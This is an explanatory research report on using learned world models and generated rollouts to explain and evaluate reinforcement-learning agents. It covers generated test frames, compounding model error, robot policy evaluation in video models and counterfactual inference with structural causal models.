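Rupprecht and colleagues train a generator to produce game frames and then search its output for frames that reveal a weakness in the agent, so they don't need to wait for an important situation to occur or send an agent to find one.

The generator learns from 10,000 frames of the agent's play, with 10% of the actions chosen at random. It compresses each frame into 100 numbers and learns to redraw the frame from them. Small details such as the ball in Pong can decide what the agent does, so the training gives more weight to the parts of the frame that affect the agent's output and penalises redrawn frames that change it. The method then adjusts the 100 numbers step by step until the frame they produce scores well on a chosen target. One target is a low value for even the best action, which finds situations the agent rates as hopeless. Another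 is a large gap between the values of the best and worst actions, which HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose among recorded states rather than to create new ones.

In Seaquest, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for generated frames in which the agent valued a particular action highly. Whichever action they chose, many of the frames showed the submarine almost out of oxygen, when the only sensible action is to go up. They suspected that the agent hadn't learned the role of oxygen. When they ran it in the real game, it mostly died of suffocation. They acknowledge that someone could have found this flaw in the 10,000 recorded frames, but point out that checking a handful of generated ones is much quicker.

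A second case involves a situation missing from the training data. The researchers trained a driving agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed carefully, then generated 16 scenes in which the agent expected a poor outcome. The scenes included other cars and red lights but no imminent collision with a person. The researchers concluded that the agent probably didn't recognise the danger to pedestrians. The agent did run people over in a new environment with distracted pedestrians.

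The prediction was right, but the generated scenes could have looked the same for another reason. The generator is trained on frames of the agent's own driving, and if these came from the same environment with careful pedestrians, few or none showed people in front of a moving car. The generator might then have failed to produce such a scene even for an agent that treated it as dangerous. The generated scenes were useful because they suggested the test with distracted pedestrians, which provided the real evidence.

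Reddy and colleagues developed a way to search for whole trajectories. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, describe a method called ReQueST, which learns what a user wants an agent to do. It invents behaviour, asks the user to label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and trains a reward model on the answers. The method is meant for teaching agents rather than explaining them, but it faces the same problem of reaching situations that ordinary runs miss. It chooses each trajectory by solving

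$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log \hat{p}(\tau)$$

$J$ measures how informative the trajectory would be. ReQueST uses four versions of it, which favour uncertain predicted reward, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or behaviour that is new to the reward model. In a car-racing game, the car left the road as fast as possible in the low-reward trajectory and slowed down at the edge in the uncertain one. $\hat{p}(\tau)$ is the trajectory's likelihood under a model of the environment, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\lambda$ at zero, the search for new behaviour took the car to the blank space beyond the edge of the map.

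Here $\hat{p}(\tau)$ contains no policy term, unlike the trajectory probabilities used to describe an agent. The search picks whatever actions make $J$ large, so the result shows what might happen in the environment, not what a particular agent would do. Explaining an agent would require letting its policy choose the actions and searching only over starting states.

ReQueST did best in a navigation task where the agent trained in one corner of a map and was tested in the opposite corner, near a trap. Methods that used feedback on real training runs never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. But Reddy and colleagues had written the rules of movement into the model by hand and set $\lambda$ to zero, so the search could place the agent anywhere on the map. In a task of recognising handwritten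 digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4, but the image generator had already learned from all ten.

Only the car-racing task used a learned model of what happens next, and there the training and test runs started from the same distribution of states. ReQueST still beat the methods that used real runs, mostly because its queries covered more varied and more dangerous driving. Reddy and colleagues got their best results in this task when they kept the search strictly within the model's predictions. The experiment therefore supports using a learned model to generate situations that an ordinary policy seldom enters, but it doesn't test situations missing from the model's own data. When the researchers removed the difference between training and test in the other two tasks, ReQueST did no better than the methods that used real runs,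 and sometimes did worse. All the "users" in these experiments were programs that knew the correct labels.

### Drawing a situation and having evidence for it

In this report, a source's *nominal coverage* is the share of questions for which it produces any example, and its *supported coverage* is the share for which it produces an example backed by enough relevant data. Nearest-neighbour retrieval without a distance limit has a nominal coverage of 100%. So does a generator that produces an example for every question, even when the situation, such as a blocked aisle, is missing from its training data.

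*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) shows what unsupported predictions can look like. Hansen and Wang trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and tested it on ten new ones. When such a model receives an image of an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. Every later prediction then takes place in the wrong maze. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a model that redraws a picture of a blocked aisle as a clear one before the robot has moved.

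Hansen and Wang measured how well the model could reproduce a single image, without predicting anything. It scored 38.3 decibels on familiar tasks and 17.3 on new ones. Each drop of 10 decibels means ten times as much squared error, so the error on new tasks was more than a hundred times as large. Giving underrepresented tasks more weight in training didn't improve the score on new tasks, since the missing information wasn't in the data.

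Some real experience of the new tasks made a large difference. The table compares the model's rollouts with repeating the last real frame. A score of zero means the model does no better than this repetition.

| Additional data: 50 runs per task | Rollout score on the new tasks (decibels) |
|---|---|
| None | −12.4 |
| Agent takes no action | +0.7 |
| Random actions | +2.7 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 |
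| Runs chosen where the model seemed likely to fail | +3.0 |
| Human play | +3.9 |

Without extra data, the model's video was far less accurate than a still image. Adding even runs in which the agent did nothing fixed most of this, probably because they showed the model what the new scenes look like. Adding varied behaviour helped further. The comparison somewhat favours the expert and human data, because half of the test runs came from experts and half from human play. Hansen and Wang caution that their results may not hold for much larger models or real robots.

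The warehouse operator could likewise stage 50 encounters with a pallet to improve the model, but recordings of those encounters would usually make better explanations than the model's predictions. The improved model would be more useful for variations that nobody staged, such as a pallet a metre further down the aisle.

The training data can support a prediction without containing an exact match. A model trained on runs that include pallets in the loading bay and robots stopping in front of shelves might correctly predict a robot stopping in front of a pallet. The operator can test this kind of generalisation by removing all runs with another known obstacle from the training set, retraining the model, and comparing its predictions with the removed runs. Uncertainty estimates can also flag doubtful predictions, although they have weaknesses too.

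### How much of a rollout is old footage

A model can also fail to extend coverage because it reproduces its training data. If a generated run is nearly a copy of recorded run 212, the operator learns nothing from it that looking up run 212 wouldn't have shown.

In *Imagined Memorisation*, Ng (2026) looked for signs of this in two world models, DreamerV3 and IRIS, on four Atari games. Ng used *membership inference*, which tries to tell whether a trajectory was in a model's training data. In one version of the test, the model receives the start of a trajectory and the actions that followed, then generates the next frames. If the generated frames are unusually close to the real ones, the test classifies the trajectory as training data.

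The strongest result came from IRIS playing Ms. Pac-Man, with an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a random training trajectory above a random one from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test correctly identified 98% of the training trajectories and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. One version of the abstract gives this result for 30 imagined frames, and another gives it for 45. For DreamerV3 on the game Krull, the AUC was only 0.682.

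An AUC of 0.999 measures how reliably the two groups can be told apart, not the percentage of imagined frames that are copies. A model can make noticeable errors on its training data and still score this high if its errors elsewhere are consistently larger. The test also supplied the opening and the actions of each trajectory, so it doesn't measure how often the model would replay old footage when a user chooses the starting point and a policy selects the actions.

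Another difficulty is that the comparison trajectories, which were not in the training data, came from a different policy and so tended to show different situations. A model that had copied nothing could still predict them less accurately because they were less familiar. A second test, based on the model's training loss, identified none of the IRIS model's training trajectories at the same 1% error rate, and five of its eight evaluations across the audit scored below chance. According to Ng, the two tests disagree because the difference in policies disrupts the loss scores but not the comparison of images. A cleaner test would collect all the runs with one policy and randomly leave half of them out of training.

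An explainer can check whether a rollout is a copy by searching the training data for its closest match. Rupprecht and colleagues did this for single frames. In 73% of cases, more than a fifth of the pixels differed substantially between the generated frame and the closest training frame, so their generator wasn't just replaying its data. But a frame full of errors would also pass this test, because the test measures novelty rather than accuracy. The same search works for a whole rollout if it compares the actions and the positions of important objects as well as the pixels. If it finds a nearly identical recorded run, the operator should show the recording instead.

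## Distribution shift and accumulated model error

Showing a recording instead of a near-identical rollout helps only while the recording still reflects how the robot behaves. The operator may have retrained the robot since run 212 or moved it to another building. Either change causes *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which data was collected and those in which the data, or a model trained on it, is used. Learned models cause another kind of shift, because they can present the agent with states it has never encountered.

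### Three shifts and what they harm

*Policy shift* occurs when the recordings come from an older or different policy. It mainly harms recorded examples, which may show choices the current policy would rarely make. It can also harm a model trained on those recordings. For example, if the retrained robot prefers the long aisle, the model has only about 50 trips there to learn from.

This indirect harm can be large. In *WorldSample*, Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a video model on human demonstrations of robot tasks, which cover a narrow range of actions. When they added the robot's own trial runs, including its failures and recoveries, the quality of the predicted video rose by 19.4 decibels, which means the squared error fell by a factor of almost 90.

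*Deployment shift* occurs when an agent works somewhere it was not trained. Its training logs may then reveal little about its behaviour, just as ordinary runs revealed little about how Frost and colleagues' agent would act in an unfamiliar room. A model trained on those logs is also unreliable in the new place. Recordings made in the new place help with both problems. Any odd behaviour they capture is real, and the user should see it.

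*Model-induced shift* occurs when the model predicts states that differ from any real state the agent has encountered. It affects only generated trajectories, and it can change the agent's actions. Suppose the warehouse robot always stops for a solid pallet, but the model renders the pallet fainter in each frame until it disappears. The robot drives on in the rollout, and the operator wrongly concludes that it ignores pallets.

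*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) reports a case in which a language model played a text adventure while a learned model predicted the game's replies. The player tried the command "dance" unprompted. The learned model replied that it couldn't dance there, but also awarded it ten points. The player concluded that amusing actions earn points and tried "sing", so its second command was a response to a false reward. In another rollout, the predicted reply ended with text in the format of the player's own decisions, so the learned model had written part of the behaviour that the rollout was supposed to show. Neither error depends on the agent recognising that it is in a simulation, which can also change its behaviour.

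### How small errors add up

There is a limit to how far rollouts can depart from reality if every one-step prediction is accurate enough. To state it, researchers measure the difference between two probability distributions by their *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any event. It equals one minus their overlap:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |p(x)-q(x)| = 1-\sum_x \min\{p(x),\,q(x)\}$$

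For example, suppose the true probabilities are 0.99 that the next aisle is clear and 0.01 that it is blocked, while the model gives 0.97 and 0.03. The overlap is 0.97 + 0.01 = 0.98, so the total variation distance is 0.02.

Now suppose that the total variation between the true and predicted next states is at most $e$ at every state and action. The overlap at each step is then at least $1-e$. The real and generated runs use the same policy and start distribution, so their trajectory probabilities differ only in the transition terms. The smaller of two products is never less than the product of the smaller factors. For a trajectory of $H$ steps, this gives

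$$\min\{p_\pi(\tau),\hat p_\pi(\tau)\} \;\ge\; p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,\min\{p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),\,\hat p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\}$$

The next step is to add up both sides over all trajectories, starting with the last state. Summing over that state gives a factor of at least $1-e$, whatever came before. Summing over the last action gives a factor of 1, because the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Repeating this for all $H$ steps shows that the overlap is at least $(1-e)^H$, and therefore

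$$\mathrm{TV}(p_\pi,\hat p_\pi) \;\le\; 1-(1-e)^H$$

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, use the same overlap argument for the distribution of states after a given number of steps. Older proofs add $e$ for each step, so with $e = 0.02$ their bound reaches 100% after 50 steps and no longer provides a limit.

With the same $e$, the overlap bound is $1-0.98^5 \approx 10\%$ for 5 steps and $1-0.98^{50} \approx 64\%$ for 50. If five-step rollouts show the robot entering the short aisle 30% of the time, then, ignoring sampling error, the true figure is between about 20% and 40%. If the robot acts once a second, a 40-second trip has 40 steps, and the one-step error would have to be below about 0.13% to keep the bound below 5% for the whole trip.

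These figures are worst cases. Lobel and Parr describe an environment that reaches the limit. In reality the agent always stays in one state, but in the model it has a probability $e$ of slipping into another state at each step and can never return. The chance that it hasn't slipped after $H$ steps is exactly $(1-e)^H$. Most models are less accurate in some states than in others, and a rollout may never visit the worst ones. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a related bound on the error in expected reward, based on the average model error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. Poor predictions about the loading bay therefore don't increase this bound if the policy never goes there in the model.

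Many differences between trajectories also don't matter to the user. If a deterministic model gets one pixel of the next camera image wrong, the total variation is 1, its maximum, even if the robot then does exactly the right thing.

The larger practical problem is that $e$ cannot be estimated where there are no data, because estimating it requires real next states to compare with the predictions. The operator's 500 runs contain about 21,000 seconds of driving through the two aisles, and a model might predict nearly all of it correctly. If the same model predicts that the robot drives through a pallet, its error at that step is 1 and the bound rises to 100%, but no test on clear-aisle runs would reveal this. The bound based on average error has the same weakness, since it averages over states that the model produces, some of which have no real counterpart in the data.

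### Five moves ahead in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared how well rollouts and the agents' own plans predict what an agent will do. Their agents played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a character pushes four boxes onto four targets. The character can't pull a box, so a careless push can make a level impossible to finish.

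They used four agents, each trained on 25 million steps of play.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Information used to predict them |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Searches a learned model with a fixed procedure | The sequence its search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns for itself how to use a learned model | All the sequences it simulated |
| DRC | Has no model but behaves as if it plans | Its internal activations, or a rollout |
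| IMPALA | Doesn't plan | Its internal activations, or a rollout |

For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network, the predictor, on up to 50,000 steps of the finished agent's play and tested it on another 10,000. The predictor had to predict the agent's next five actions, and its output counted as correct only if all five were right. It also had to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen tile within five steps. The researchers painted this tile blue, but it had no effect on the game.

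When the predictor for MuZero was given only the current state and action, it predicted all five actions correctly 40% of the time. With MuZero's plan, its accuracy rose to 87%. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount. The internal activations of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved predictions of actions but didn't improve predictions about the blue tile, probably because an agent doesn't need to represent a tile that doesn't affect its reward.

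For DRC and IMPALA, the predictor also received five-step rollouts of each policy in a separately trained world model that the agents didn't use. These rollouts worked even better than the planners' plans. The world model was almost perfect apart from slight blurring, so the agents behaved nearly the same in it as in the real game. One rollout was enough because the game and the policies were deterministic.

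Chung and colleagues then made the world models worse in three ways. They shrank the main layers to a quarter of their normal width, made the game ignore 25% of the agent's actions at random, or displayed the character up to one step away from its true position. Action predictions generally lost less accuracy with plans than with rollouts. Results for the blue tile were mixed.

In the images the small model generated, the character pushed a box through a wall and the blue tile vanished. When some actions had no effect in the game, the character gradually faded, because the model couldn't represent two possible positions and blurred them together. When the displayed position was unreliable, the character disappeared. Chung and colleagues suggest that the simulated agent "may be confused" by states it never met in training. A plan can still work despite such errors because the search only needs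 good predictions of rewards and values.

Differences between the agents could explain part of the result, however, because the researchers tested plans on MuZero and Thinker but rollouts on DRC and IMPALA. They didn't try rollouts on the planners, because a planner has to plan again at every simulated step and would need a model that stays accurate for ten steps. They also trained only one agent of each type for each of the harder conditions, compared with three for the main experiment. Their world model is deterministic, which puts it at a disadvantage in a random game. A model that samples one outcome at a time would at least keep the character visible.

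The predictor also learned how much weight to give the rollouts. If they had consistent errors, it could correct for those errors or ignore the rollouts. A person who watches a single rollout has no such training, so these accuracy figures may overstate how useful rollouts are as explanations. For an agent that plans, the results support showing the plan when the world model's accuracy is in doubt.

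### Short rollouts from recorded states

Given the bound, the simplest remedy is to stop rollouts early. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained agents on short rollouts that started from states in the agent's stored experience. These rollouts begin without error because the first state is real, and their short length limits how far errors can grow. Rigter and colleagues cite this work to explain why most later methods also limit imagined trajectories to a few steps.

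A short rollout may end before anything worth explaining happens. A five-second rollout from the warehouse junction shows which aisle the robot chooses, but the robot takes 20 seconds to reach the pallet. The operator could start the rollout closer to the pallet if a recording of that part of the trip exists, but the lack of such a recording may be why the operator is using a model.

Xue and colleagues accept a similar limit when training robots. They slightly change a recorded sequence of actions and have the model predict the result, so the generated trajectories stay close to recorded ones. This might show an operator what would happen if the robot turned a little later, but it wouldn't show how the robot would behave in a new building.

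Rigter and colleagues tried to keep errors from building up by generating all the steps of a trajectory together. Their method starts with random states and actions and repeatedly refines the whole sequence, using the policy to shift the actions towards those it would produce. Over short trajectories it was more accurate than most step-by-step models, and about as accurate as the best of them with less computation. Over long trajectories it did no better than the others, so these still need to be treated with caution.

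### Detecting a hallucinated rollout

Another remedy is to train several models and distrust predictions on which they disagree. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, train $K$ small networks alongside the main world model. Each network $f_k$ predicts a compressed version of the next observation, and the spread of the predictions around their mean $\bar f$ measures the uncertainty:

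$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert f_k(s,a)-\bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2$$

Uncertainty normally grows during a rollout, so the method keeps a running average and standard deviation of the uncertainty at each step. It flags states whose uncertainty is well above the average for their step and discards any rollout with too many flagged states. The agent learns only from the remaining rollouts. In a driving simulator, agents trained this way earned an average reward of 476, compared with 375 for DreamerV3, which Liu and colleagues built on. But their method also uses uncertainty to guide exploration, so this comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed.

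The filter would need to be stricter for explanations. It keeps rollouts with a few doubtful states because they can help an agent learn, but one impossible step can ruin an example shown to a user. It also compares each rollout's uncertainty with the average at the same step, so if nearly all rollouts go wrong by step 15, that average rises and the filter may flag none. A fixed limit on uncertainty, set using recorded runs, would avoid this.

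Agreement between the networks is weak evidence of accuracy when they share a gap in their data, because they may all make the same mistake. Extra networks also take more compute to train and run.

Hansen and Wang looked for signs of rollout error within a single model. One test converts a predicted state into a picture and back, then measures how much the state has changed. Another measures how unstable the prediction is while the model refines it. The third repeats the prediction with different random noise and measures the spread. All three measures had rank correlations of about 0.80 in absolute value with the actual rollout error across 9,000 held-out sequences.

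These sequences came from 200 different tasks that the model had trained on. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between easy and hard tasks, which wouldn't help an operator find the bad step in one warehouse rollout. There is some evidence from unfamiliar scenes, though. On ten new tasks, the picture test averaged 3.86, which fell to about 1.0 after the model had trained on human play in those tasks. The test could still miss a mistake that looks normal. If the model redraws a blocked aisle as an ordinary clear one, the conversion should preserve that picture well.

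Other work tries to recognise hallucinations or locate them. *HaWMPO* (2026) uses recorded actions to generate video clips, compares each clip with the real footage, and trains a detector to estimate the size of the error. The detector can score clips that have no real counterpart, but it has learned only from errors in recorded situations. *MEND* (2026) reports that a small part of the model's internal representation contains a disproportionate share of the error, and describes a way to find and correct that part without labelled examples. An explainer could use such a method to mark the doubtful region of a frame, so that users don't base a conclusion on it.

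### Checks against held-out runs

The most direct way to check the model is to keep some recordings out of training and see whether it reproduces them. If the operator feeds in the recorded actions, any difference comes from the model alone. Letting the policy act on the predicted images is a harder test, because a small visual error can change the policy's next action. An explainer needs both tests, since a user will see the policy acting inside the model.

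The model must also respond to the actions it receives. Hansen and Wang describe rollouts that look realistic but hardly depend on what the agent does. They test for this by swapping actions between recorded sequences. If the prediction error rises by less than 10%, they conclude that the model is not using the actions. On the ten new tasks, their original model's error rose by only 12%.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies inside several video models, starting from the first frame of held-out real runs. They measured how closely each model's predictions matched the real footage over 40 seconds. The table gives the results for five of the models in decibels, where higher values mean a closer match.

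| Video model | 0–8 seconds | 16–24 seconds | 32–40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 14.05 | 7.24 | 6.88 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 13.65 | 13.40 | 12.83 |
| Wan 2.2 | 14.35 | 10.97 | 10.09 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14.46 | 13.63 | 13.37 |
| Wan 2.1 with added memory | 19.82 | 17.52 | 17.41 |

SVD was slightly better than Cosmos at first but far worse by the end, so testing only on short clips can lead to choosing the wrong model. Adding a memory that keeps the first frame and a summary of earlier ones helped throughout. Much of the loss comes early and some models change little afterwards, so errors don't always grow steadily.

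Ma and colleagues also had people score generated runs from 0 to 3, mainly on whether the task ended as it did in reality. Measures that reward a steady background would be misleading substitutes for these scores. Their correlation with the scores was −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly steady background. Visual fidelity measures had the highest correlation of any group, 0.78, partly because the human scores also gave credit for visual quality.

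Held-out recordings can only test situations that someone has recorded. They also need to come from the current policy, or the test may miss states that the policy now visits. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model adjusted to familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

### Robot policies in video models and in real trials

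The largest tests of learned models against reality come from robotics. Real trials are slow and expensive, so researchers run policies in video models and check whether the predicted success rates match the real ones. They usually report two measures. The Pearson correlation is 1 if real and predicted success rates lie on a rising straight line, even if every predicted rate is half the real one. The *mean maximum rank violation* measures ranking mistakes. For each policy, it takes the largest gap in real success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps across policies. A score of 0 means the ranking is perfect.

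In an early test, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its video model preserved the relative ranking of policies. The model reproduced robot arm movements well but was less accurate for the objects the arms touched. Later papers report high correlations. *SC3-Eval* (2026) reports 0.929 over seven policies, with a rank violation of 0.119, and *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877. The PlayWorld model was trained on data from a single policy that played freely with objects, yet it worked for policies that behaved quite differently, which suggests that varied data can make up for some policy shift.

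These numbers have wide margins of error. *PlayWorld* used 20 real trials per policy, so a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. If the SC3-Eval correlation comes from one point per policy, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.99.

A ranking can also be correct even when the success rates behind it have large errors. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) tested four policies, from one at the start of training to a fully trained one, on opening and closing drawers.

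| Policy | Success in the video model | Success on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Second | 55.6% | 63.0% |
| Third | 58.3% | 79.7% |
| Fully trained | 69.4% | 87.1% |

The model ranked the four policies in the right order, but it made the worst one look better than it is and the other three look worse than they are. The real figures come from earlier, separate trials, so nobody can match a generated run with a real one.

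Many models tend to show agents succeeding when they would fail. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it tested made tasks easier than they are. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) gives an example in which a robot's actions fail to pick up a cup in a simulator, but the video model shows the robot lifting the cup and emptying it. Someone who used that video to explain the robot's behaviour would describe a skill the robot doesn't have.

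One cause is that robot datasets contain far more successes than failures. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, try to correct this without filming more failures. They alter successful actions, for example by closing the gripper at the wrong moment, and train the model to produce videos that follow the altered actions and look physically plausible. No real footage of these failures exists, so the model learns from other networks' evaluations and may inherit their errors.

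*DreamTrue* (2026) also trains on altered actions. It tested 240 action sequences from four policies and compared the predicted outcomes with those from a simulator. For a policy that always fails, the trend line for the earlier models predicts about 9% success. The new model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. But the researchers supplied the actions in advance, so the policies never responded to the generated images, and the test does not measure model-induced shift.

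Computing shortcuts can also change the result. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared models that refine each prediction in several passes. With only two passes, some ranked a policy called Octo above one called OpenVLA, although OpenVLA does better on a real robot.

Comparing success rates is a weak test of a model used for explanations. Suppose a robot succeeds from 50 of 100 starting positions, and the model predicts success only from the other 50. The rates match, but every generated rollout shows the wrong outcome. A better test compares each generated run with a real one from the same start. Ma and colleagues do this, and *SC3-Eval* reports that its model reproduces the way individual runs fail. *WorldFailBench* (2026) is designed mainly for this kind of comparison. It runs the same policy from matching starts in the video model and in a simulator or on a real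 robot, then compares what went wrong and at what stage.

The strongest evidence about unfamiliar situations comes from Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), which compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. In familiar scenes, the model ranked the policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. The researchers then edited the starting images to add coloured cloths, soft toys or new objects to pick up, and built matching real scenes. For their best policy, the model correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble and soft toys the least. The correlation with real success rates was 0.86, although it rests on only a few types of change.

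The runs lasted eight seconds, and small objects remained difficult to simulate. In one video, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Choromanski and colleagues also used the model to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot touches a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closes a laptop with scissors lying on it. When they staged these scenes with real props, the robot behaved the same way. They don't report how often the model predicted dangerous behaviour that the real robot didn't show, so we can't tell from these examples how many such warnings would be false.

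## What would have happened if the agent had acted differently

The warehouse operator may want to know whether a particular run would have gone better if the robot had taken the other aisle. Even a model with no prediction errors may not be enough to tell, because the answer can depend on chance events in that run.

### A matched case, a forecast and a counterfactual

Suppose the packing station is busy in one run in ten, at random. When it is busy, it can't accept goods until 90 seconds after the robot leaves the junction. The robot can't tell from the junction whether the station is busy. In one run, it takes the long aisle and delivers its goods after 90 seconds instead of the usual 60. The short aisle was clear, and the operator asks how long that route would have taken.

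The operator could look for a *matched case*, a recorded run in which the robot took the short aisle from the same junction. The closest match will probably show a delivery in 40 seconds. A *forecast* starts a new run from the junction with the robot taking the short aisle and averages over the possible outcomes, which gives 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 45 seconds. A *counterfactual* keeps the chance events of the observed run. The robot would have arrived sooner but waited longer because the station was busy, and it would still have delivered after 90 seconds.

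The forecast is the right answer for an operator planning the next run, but only the counterfactual shows that the choice of aisle made no difference in this run. The contrastive rollouts of van der Waa and colleagues are also forecasts.

A counterfactual in this section describes what would have followed if the agent had taken a different action. Saulières uses the term "counterfactual explanations" for explanations that change the agent's input instead, such as the generated game frames of Olson and colleagues.

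### When a matched record misleads

Suppose other robots send a radio warning whenever the short aisle is crowded, and the robot then takes the long one. The log stores camera images but not radio messages. The operator picks a long-aisle run, finds a short-aisle run with the same camera image, and concludes that the short aisle would have saved 20 seconds. But every recorded trip down the short aisle was made when it wasn't crowded. Something missing from the record influenced both the action and the outcome, which statisticians call *confounding*. Collecting more runs doesn't help, and a model trained on the same log will reproduce the error.

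*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a medical example with 1,000 simulated sepsis patients. The policy that treated the patients had access to their glucose levels and diabetes status. Oberst and Sontag removed both from the record, then used the rest to learn a model of the patients and a new treatment policy. The model predicted that the new policy would do better than the old one, but it did much worse in the simulator.

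In this simulator, a patient goes home once all four vital signs are normal and all treatment has stopped. The model had no glucose data, so it learned that stopping treatment usually leads to discharge when the other three signs are normal. For one patient who died, the model predicted a quick discharge under the new policy, which would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag attribute the error to the missing data and the rarity of glucose problems. The old policy probably made the error worse because it had access to glucose levels, so it could stop treatment when glucose was normal and continue when it wasn't.

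*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) sets out two conditions under which logged data yield a correct estimate of an action's effect. The record must contain everything the policy used to make its choice, apart from independent randomness, and the alternative action must sometimes occur in the same circumstances. Hidden facts about the world, such as an object's weight, cause no confounding if they had no unrecorded influence on the choice. The first condition is easier to meet for a software agent than for a doctor, because engineers can save the policy's exact input. The second fails for an agent that always chooses the same action in a given situation.

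### Infer, change, predict

To keep the chance events of a run, an explainer needs a model that separates chance from everything else. A *structural causal model* does this by writing each transition as a fixed function $f$ of the state, the action and a random term $u_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Counterfactual inference then takes three steps:

1. Infer the chance events. Find the values of $u_t$ that could have produced the observed transition, and how probable each one is.
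2. Change the action from $a_t$ to the alternative $a'$.
3. Predict again, using the inferred values of $u_t$ instead of new random ones.

In the packing-station example, $u$ determines whether the station is busy. A delivery time of 90 seconds through the long aisle means the station was busy, so the third step gives 90 seconds for the short aisle too. If several values of $u$ fit the observation, the result is a range of outcomes with probabilities.

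When nothing is random, the first step is unnecessary and the forecast is also the counterfactual. Liu and Chen (2026) study such a setting in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They change the velocity of one of two colliding objects by editing a model's internal state once, then let the model predict the next 12 steps. They can check the prediction exactly by making the same change in the simulator.

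A simulator can also provide exact counterfactuals in a random environment if it can replay the same chance events with a different action. Restoring the random seed may not be enough, because the new action can change the order in which the program uses its random numbers.

### A failed, and nobody tried B

Without a replay, we may not be able to determine what would have happened, even if we know the transition probabilities exactly. Suppose actions A and B each succeed half the time, and the agent tried A and failed. Let $q$ be the probability that B would have succeeded. The table shows how often each pair of results must occur.

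| | B would succeed | B would fail |
|---|---|---|
| A would succeed | $(1-q)/2$ | $q/2$ |
| A would fail | $q/2$ | $(1-q)/2$ |

Every row and column adds up to one half, whatever the value of $q$, so any value from 0 to 1 fits the known success rates. If a single coin toss decides both results and heads means success for either action, then $q = 0$. If heads means success for A and tails means success for B, then $q = 1$. If each action has its own coin, $q = 1/2$. A perfect forecast gives B a 50% chance of success in all three cases. No amount of ordinary data can distinguish these cases, because nobody sees the results of both actions in the same event.

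Choosing B every time would turn a share $q/2$ of all runs from failure into success and another $q/2$ from success into failure. The overall success rate would therefore stay at one half for any value of $q$, but which runs succeed depends on the mechanism.

The probabilities can still narrow the answer. If A succeeds with probability $a$ and B with probability $b$, then

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{b-a}{1-a}\Big) \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \frac{b}{1-a}\Big)$$

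Suppose A succeeds in 50% of runs and B in 90%. Even if B succeeds in every run where A does, it must also succeed in another 40% of runs. Those come from the 50% in which A fails, so $q$, the share of A's failures in which B would have succeeded, is at least 80%. An operator could report "between 80% and 100%" without assuming anything about the mechanism.

A more powerful world model doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) considers generative models that turn random noise into an outcome. It proves that the noise can be relabelled separately for each action without changing any of the model's ordinary predictions. Recovering the noise behind the observed outcome and reusing it with another action therefore doesn't settle what would have happened, because two models can fit all the data perfectly and still predict different outcomes for every counterfactual.

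### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag fill this gap with an assumption about how chance selects the next state. Each possible state $j$ gets a score, and the highest score wins:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \big\{\log p(j \mid s_t, a_t) + g_j\big\}$$

The $g_j$ are independent random numbers from the Gumbel distribution, so the formula selects each state with exactly its probability $p$. To obtain a counterfactual, the explainer draws many sets of $g_j$, keeps those that reproduce the observed transition, and puts them into the same formula with the new action's probabilities. This works with any learned model that has a finite number of states.

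In the example with equal odds, success and failure have the same probabilities under A and B. The same random numbers therefore produce the same outcome under both actions, so B also fails and $q = 0$.

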